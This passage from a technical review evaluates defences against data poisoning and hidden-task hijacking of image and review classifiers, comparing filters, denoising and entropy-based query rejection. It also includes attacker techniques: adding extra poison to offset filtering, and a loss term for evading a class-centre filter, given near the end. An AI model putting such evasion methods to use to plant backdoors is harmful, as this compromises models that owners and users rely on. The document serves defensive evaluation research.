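| Film reviews (translator) | 63,450 | 100% | 84.63% | 100% |
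| Film reviews (translator) | 31,725 | 50% | 75.80% | 75% |
| Film reviews (translator) | 15,863 | 25% | 61.35% | 33% |
| Film reviews (translator) | 6,345 | 10% | 52.87% | 8% |

Removing half of the poison may leave a usable second task. In the translator, the attack fell close to chance only when nine-tenths of the poison was gone. The digit attack might survive an even larger loss, because it had not begun to weaken at 10,000 poisoned examples, the fewest Salem and colleagues tried.

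An attacker can also add extra poison to make up for what a filter removes. If the filter always catches a share q of the poisons, the attacker has to supply n / (1 − q) for n to survive. An attacker who wants 5,000 poisoned Yelp samples to survive needs 10,000 if the filter catches half, and 50,000 if it catches 90%, which is as many as there are clean images in CIFAR-10. Even a filter that misses some poison can make an attack much harder. However, the share it catches may change as poison is added, and some filters start removing clean images once poisons are the majority in a class.

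An owner could instead weaken the poison by adding clean data. Shi and colleagues tested this by mixing real images into the small synthetic dataset that, in their attack, the attacker supplies and the victim uses to fine-tune a model. The attack success rate fell only slightly when real images made up half of the data or less, and dropped sharply above 70%. These percentages appear to be shares of the combined dataset. The threshold does not carry over to every attack. Zhang and colleagues' attack works when about 91% of the training images are clean, possibly because 5,000 camouflaged samples are enough for the model to learn the task regardless of what else is in the dataset.

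Shi and colleagues also tried a smaller synthetic dataset. Success on ten-class hidden tasks was above 96% with 50 images per class and above 84% with 25. Utility also fell with the smaller set, because the model learns both tasks from each image.

### Filters do not thin poison evenly

In these experiments the attacker made fewer poisons, and the smaller sets were presumably about as varied as the full ones. A filter, however, removes the examples with the most unusual gradients, features or labels, so the poisons it misses may differ from those it removes.

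Suppose a filter removes 2,500 of the 5,000 camouflaged Yelp reviews. If it removes 500 from each star rating, the result should resemble Zhang and colleagues' test with 2,500 samples. But it might remove every one-star and five-star review and half of the three-star ones, and the model would then have no examples of two of the five ratings to learn from. If the model still classified 68% of reviews with the other three ratings correctly, its overall accuracy would be about 41%, far lower than we would expect if the filter had removed 2,500 reviews at random.

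The filter could also do less damage than random removal. The reviews it caught might be ambiguous ones from which the model learned little, or near-copies of samples that remained. The difference can be extreme in targeted poisoning. Yang and colleagues found about 40 effective poisons among 500, and removing those 40 would stop the attack, while removing the other 460 would not.

If a filter works during training, as EPIC does, counting the poison at the end would also understate the model's exposure to it.

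### Counting correct and mistaken removals

A filter mistakenly keeps some poisoned examples and drops some clean ones. Suppose a training set has 50,000 clean images and 5,000 poisoned ones, as in the hijacked CIFAR-10 classifier that rates reviews. Suppose a filter then catches 90% of the poisoned images and drops 10% of the clean ones.

| | Dropped | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
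| Clean | 5,000 | 45,000 | 50,000 |

Recall is the share of poisoned images that the filter drops, here 4,500 out of 5,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it drops, here 5,000 out of 50,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of dropped images that are poisoned, here 4,500 out of 9,500, or about 47%. More than half of the images this filter drops are clean, even though it classifies 90% of each kind correctly, because there are ten times as many clean images as poisoned ones.

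The poisoning rate falls from 9.1% to 1.1%. The 500 remaining poisons are a fifth of the smallest number Zhang and colleagues tested, so the second task would probably be weak, but nobody has measured how weak.

High recall can come with very low precision. When Tran and colleagues used Spectral Signatures against 500 backdoor poisons in one CIFAR-10 class, recall was at least 98.6%. But the filter removes examples from all ten classes, so precision would be at most 6.7% and the false-positive rate about 14%, even with a correct estimate of the amount of poison.

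Other tests had low recall despite removing a similar share of the data. For most of the class pairs in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Spectral Signatures caught no poisons and wrongly flagged 19% of the clean samples. In a test in *PiDAn* (2022), which proposes a competing backdoor defence, Spectral Signatures removed 15% of the samples but caught fewer than half of the poisons in ILSVRC2012, a large set of photographs, and fewer than 30% in a set of German road signs. The backdoors still had high success rates after retraining.

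### What filtering costs

Yang and colleagues compared EPIC with other defences on CIFAR-10 models attacked by Gradient Matching. They trained the models from scratch for 200 epochs, with 1% of the training images poisoned. The last column shows each accuracy as the number of mistakes on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy lost (points) | Mistakes on clean test images |
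|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 94.95% | – | 505 |
| EPIC-0.1 | 2.3% | 92.50% | 2.45 | 750 |
| EPIC-0.2 | 1.0% | 89.71% | 5.24 | 1,029 |
| EPIC-0.3 | 0.7% | 87.05% | 7.90 | 1,295 |
| Spectral Signatures | 10% | 92.99% | 1.96 | 701 |
| Activation Clustering | 11% | 90.88% | 4.07 | 912 |
| DP-SGD | 2% | 80.71% | 14.24 | 1,929 |

If a model is very accurate to begin with, losing a few points of accuracy can mean many more mistakes. EPIC-0.1 increased the model's mistakes by about half, and EPIC-0.3 more than doubled them.

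Spectral Signatures preserved the most accuracy but let through about four times as many attacks as EPIC-0.1. The stricter versions of EPIC added too little protection here to justify the accuracy they lost. Moving from EPIC-0.1 to EPIC-0.3 lowered accuracy by another 5.45 points and stopped only one or two more attacks in 100, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. An owner facing a backdoor might still need a stricter version, since Sleeper Agent still worked on about 36% of triggered images when EPIC's developers retested EPIC-0.1 against it.

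DP-SGD keeps all the data but reduced accuracy more than any of the filters did. Its effect on one attack can also be a poor predictor of its effect on another. It nearly eliminated Gradient Matching while preserving most of the model's accuracy, but it could not weaken Shi and colleagues' hidden task without also weakening the original task.

The only published figure for how much filtering reduces a hijacked model's utility seems to be an average loss of about 15%, for filtering by distance from the class centre. Zhang and colleagues do not state in their text how much EPIC reduces utility.

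Removing poison can also change accuracy on the original task, even if the filter keeps every clean example. When Salem and colleagues halved the number of disguised faces, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 85.9% to 86.7%, while a clean model scored 89.7%. In the reverse attack, which hid CIFAR-10 objects in a face classifier, the poison raised accuracy on the original task by 3.8 points. A perfect filter would undo that gain, so it would appear to do harm unless the tester compared the result with a model trained only on clean data.

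### Denoising images and rejecting queries

Salem and colleagues tried two defences that don't change the training data. One was a denoising autoencoder, which compresses each query image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. They trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images, so it should reproduce ordinary photographs better than the faint patterns that carry a hidden digit or face.

The autoencoder defence nearly eliminated both attacks but cut accuracy on the original task to about 52% in the digit attack and 44% in the face attack, presumably because it removed details the classifier needed to recognise ordinary objects.

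Some of that loss may arise because the classifier was trained on sharp images but tested on reconstructed ones. An owner could also put the training images through the autoencoder, which might let the classifier adapt and would weaken the hidden signal before the classifier could learn it. Salem and colleagues suggest denoising both the training and the test images, but they report results only for denoising the test images.

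The other defence was to reject queries according to the entropy of the model's answer,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i. With three classes, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, while three equal probabilities give 1.10. If disguised queries produced unusually high or low entropy, the owner could refuse to answer them.

The method failed because the entropies of clean and disguised images overlapped. This is unsurprising for digits, because a model that classifies 99% of them correctly is unlikely to be less certain about them than about photographs. If the overlap were complete, a threshold that blocked half of the disguised queries would also block half of the legitimate ones. An attacker whose query was blocked could hide the same digit in another container and try again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of rejection,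 only one digit in eight would be rejected three times in a row.

The threshold is also hard to choose. Salem and colleagues point out that the owner would need both clean and camouflaged samples to set it, and an owner who had camouflaged samples would already know about the attack.

### Why the costs cannot be ranked

The accuracy losses reported for these three defences can't be compared directly, because each was measured against a different attack. EPIC reduced accuracy by 2 to 8 points in tests on Gradient Matching with 1% poison. Filtering by distance from the class centre reduced it by about 15% in tests on a hidden text task with far more poison, and denoising with an autoencoder reduced it by around 40 points in tests on 40,000 disguised digits or faces. Neither of these last two defences has a published result on Gradient Matching under the conditions that Yang and colleagues used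 for EPIC.

The attack success rates also have different floors. One way to adjust for this is to calculate the share of the attacker's gain that a defence removes:

(A − A′) / (A − c)

Here A is the success rate without the defence, A′ is the rate with it and c is the score of a defeated attack. For EPIC-0.1 against Gradient Matching, the formula gives (45 − 2.3) / 45, or 95%. For the autoencoder against hidden digits, it gives (99 − 11.1) / (99 − 10), or 99%. This puts the two results on the same scale, but it can't correct for one attack being easier to stop than the other.

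Even in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of defences depends on the dataset. They compared EPIC with adversarial poisoning, a defence that creates poisons during training and adds them to the training batches so the model learns to resist them. Each defence had a medium setting that stopped nearly all the attacks.

| Dataset and attack | Accuracy lost with EPIC-0.2 | Accuracy lost with adversarial poisoning |
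|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gradient Matching, 40 epochs | 3.53 points | 1.81 points |
| Tiny ImageNet, Bullseye Polytope | 4.30 points | 8.26 points |

Adversarial poisoning reduced accuracy about half as much as EPIC did on CIFAR-10 and almost twice as much on Tiny ImageNet. It also took seven hours on Tiny ImageNet, while EPIC took one, so an owner short of computing time might choose EPIC for both datasets.

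Training length also matters. Activation Clustering lowered clean accuracy by 8.28 points in 40-epoch runs and by 4.07 points in 200-epoch runs. Without a defence, Gradient Matching succeeded 25% of the time after 40 epochs and 45% after 200, so using only short runs tests a defence against a weaker attack.

Some drawbacks do not appear in clean accuracy. The entropy threshold rejects legitimate users, and measuring distance from the class centre requires trusted data. Filters can also reduce accuracy on rare groups while barely changing overall accuracy, as EPIC did for blond men in celebrity photographs.

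### What a fair test should report

Zhang and colleagues' tests of two filters and Si and colleagues' test of ONION each provide part of the evidence an owner would need.

| | Distance from centre | EPIC | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained a model with the filter and measured the second task | Yes | Yes | No |
| Counted poisoned and clean examples caught | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, on a sample |
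| Tried several filter strengths | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| Compared with random removal | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Let the attacker adapt to the filter | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

A fair test would report the attack success rate and utility before and after filtering, alongside the score from guessing and the accuracy of a model trained on clean data. It should also run the filter on a dataset with no poison, because most datasets that owners filter probably contain no hijacking attack, and they lose clean examples whenever the filter removes data by mistake.

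Testers should count the poisoned and clean examples that the filter removed from each class. Tran and colleagues did part of this by listing how many poisons remained after filtering, alongside the retrained model's accuracy and backdoor success. From these counts, a reader could tell whether an attack survived because the filter missed the poison or because a few remaining samples were enough. Raw numbers are safer than percentages. Zhang and colleagues describe 2,500 poisons as 4.2% of a dataset with 60,000 clean images, but elsewhere they say they trained on 50,000 from CIFAR-10, which would make the poisoning rate 4.8%.

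Testing a filter at several strengths would show how much clean accuracy an owner loses for each gain in security. The tester should have a rule for choosing among those strengths that does not use the attack success rate. A real owner does not know the hidden task, so choosing a strength because it defeated that task would make the filter look better than it is.

The test also needs a control that removes the same number of examples at random. The filter in the worked example dropped 9,500 of 55,000 images. Dropping that many at random would remove about 864 of the 5,000 poisons and leave 4,136. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the Yelp attack scored below 60% with 2,500 poisons and 68% with 5,000, so 4,136 might give a score in the sixties. A filter that reduced the attack to 63% might therefore have done no better than random removal. Yang and colleagues compared EPIC with random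 subsets, but only on how closely each matched the full dataset's gradient. They do not report how often the attack succeeded after random removal.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, criticise averaging the results of targeted attacks over randomly chosen test images, because some images are much harder to poison than others and an average can hide this. They want attacks tested on the hardest images, and they suggest that defenders find the most vulnerable ones and protect those first. The equivalent in a hijacking test would be to report each hidden task and each of its classes separately. A filter that removed half the poison might noticeably weaken the face task and have no effect on digits. A filter might also stop the model from recognising four of the five star ratings, and the remaining one could still be enough to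 get the owner blamed.

Finally, the attacker should know the filter and try to evade it. To get past a filter based on distance from the class centre, the attacker could add a penalty to the Blender's loss:

L = ‖s − k‖² + ‖T(r) − F(s)‖² + λ max(0, ‖G(s) − μ‖ − R)

The first two terms make the sample s look like its container k and carry the features of the review r. In the new term, G is the features the filter uses, μ is the centre of the sample's labelled class, and R is the filter's radius. The penalty is zero inside the radius and grows outside it, and λ sets its weight. An attacker without the defender's network could use a public one for G. Training the Blender this way might weaken the hidden signal, and the test would measure any loss. The test should also let the attacker choose containers that suit the assigned labels and add poison to replace what the filter removes.
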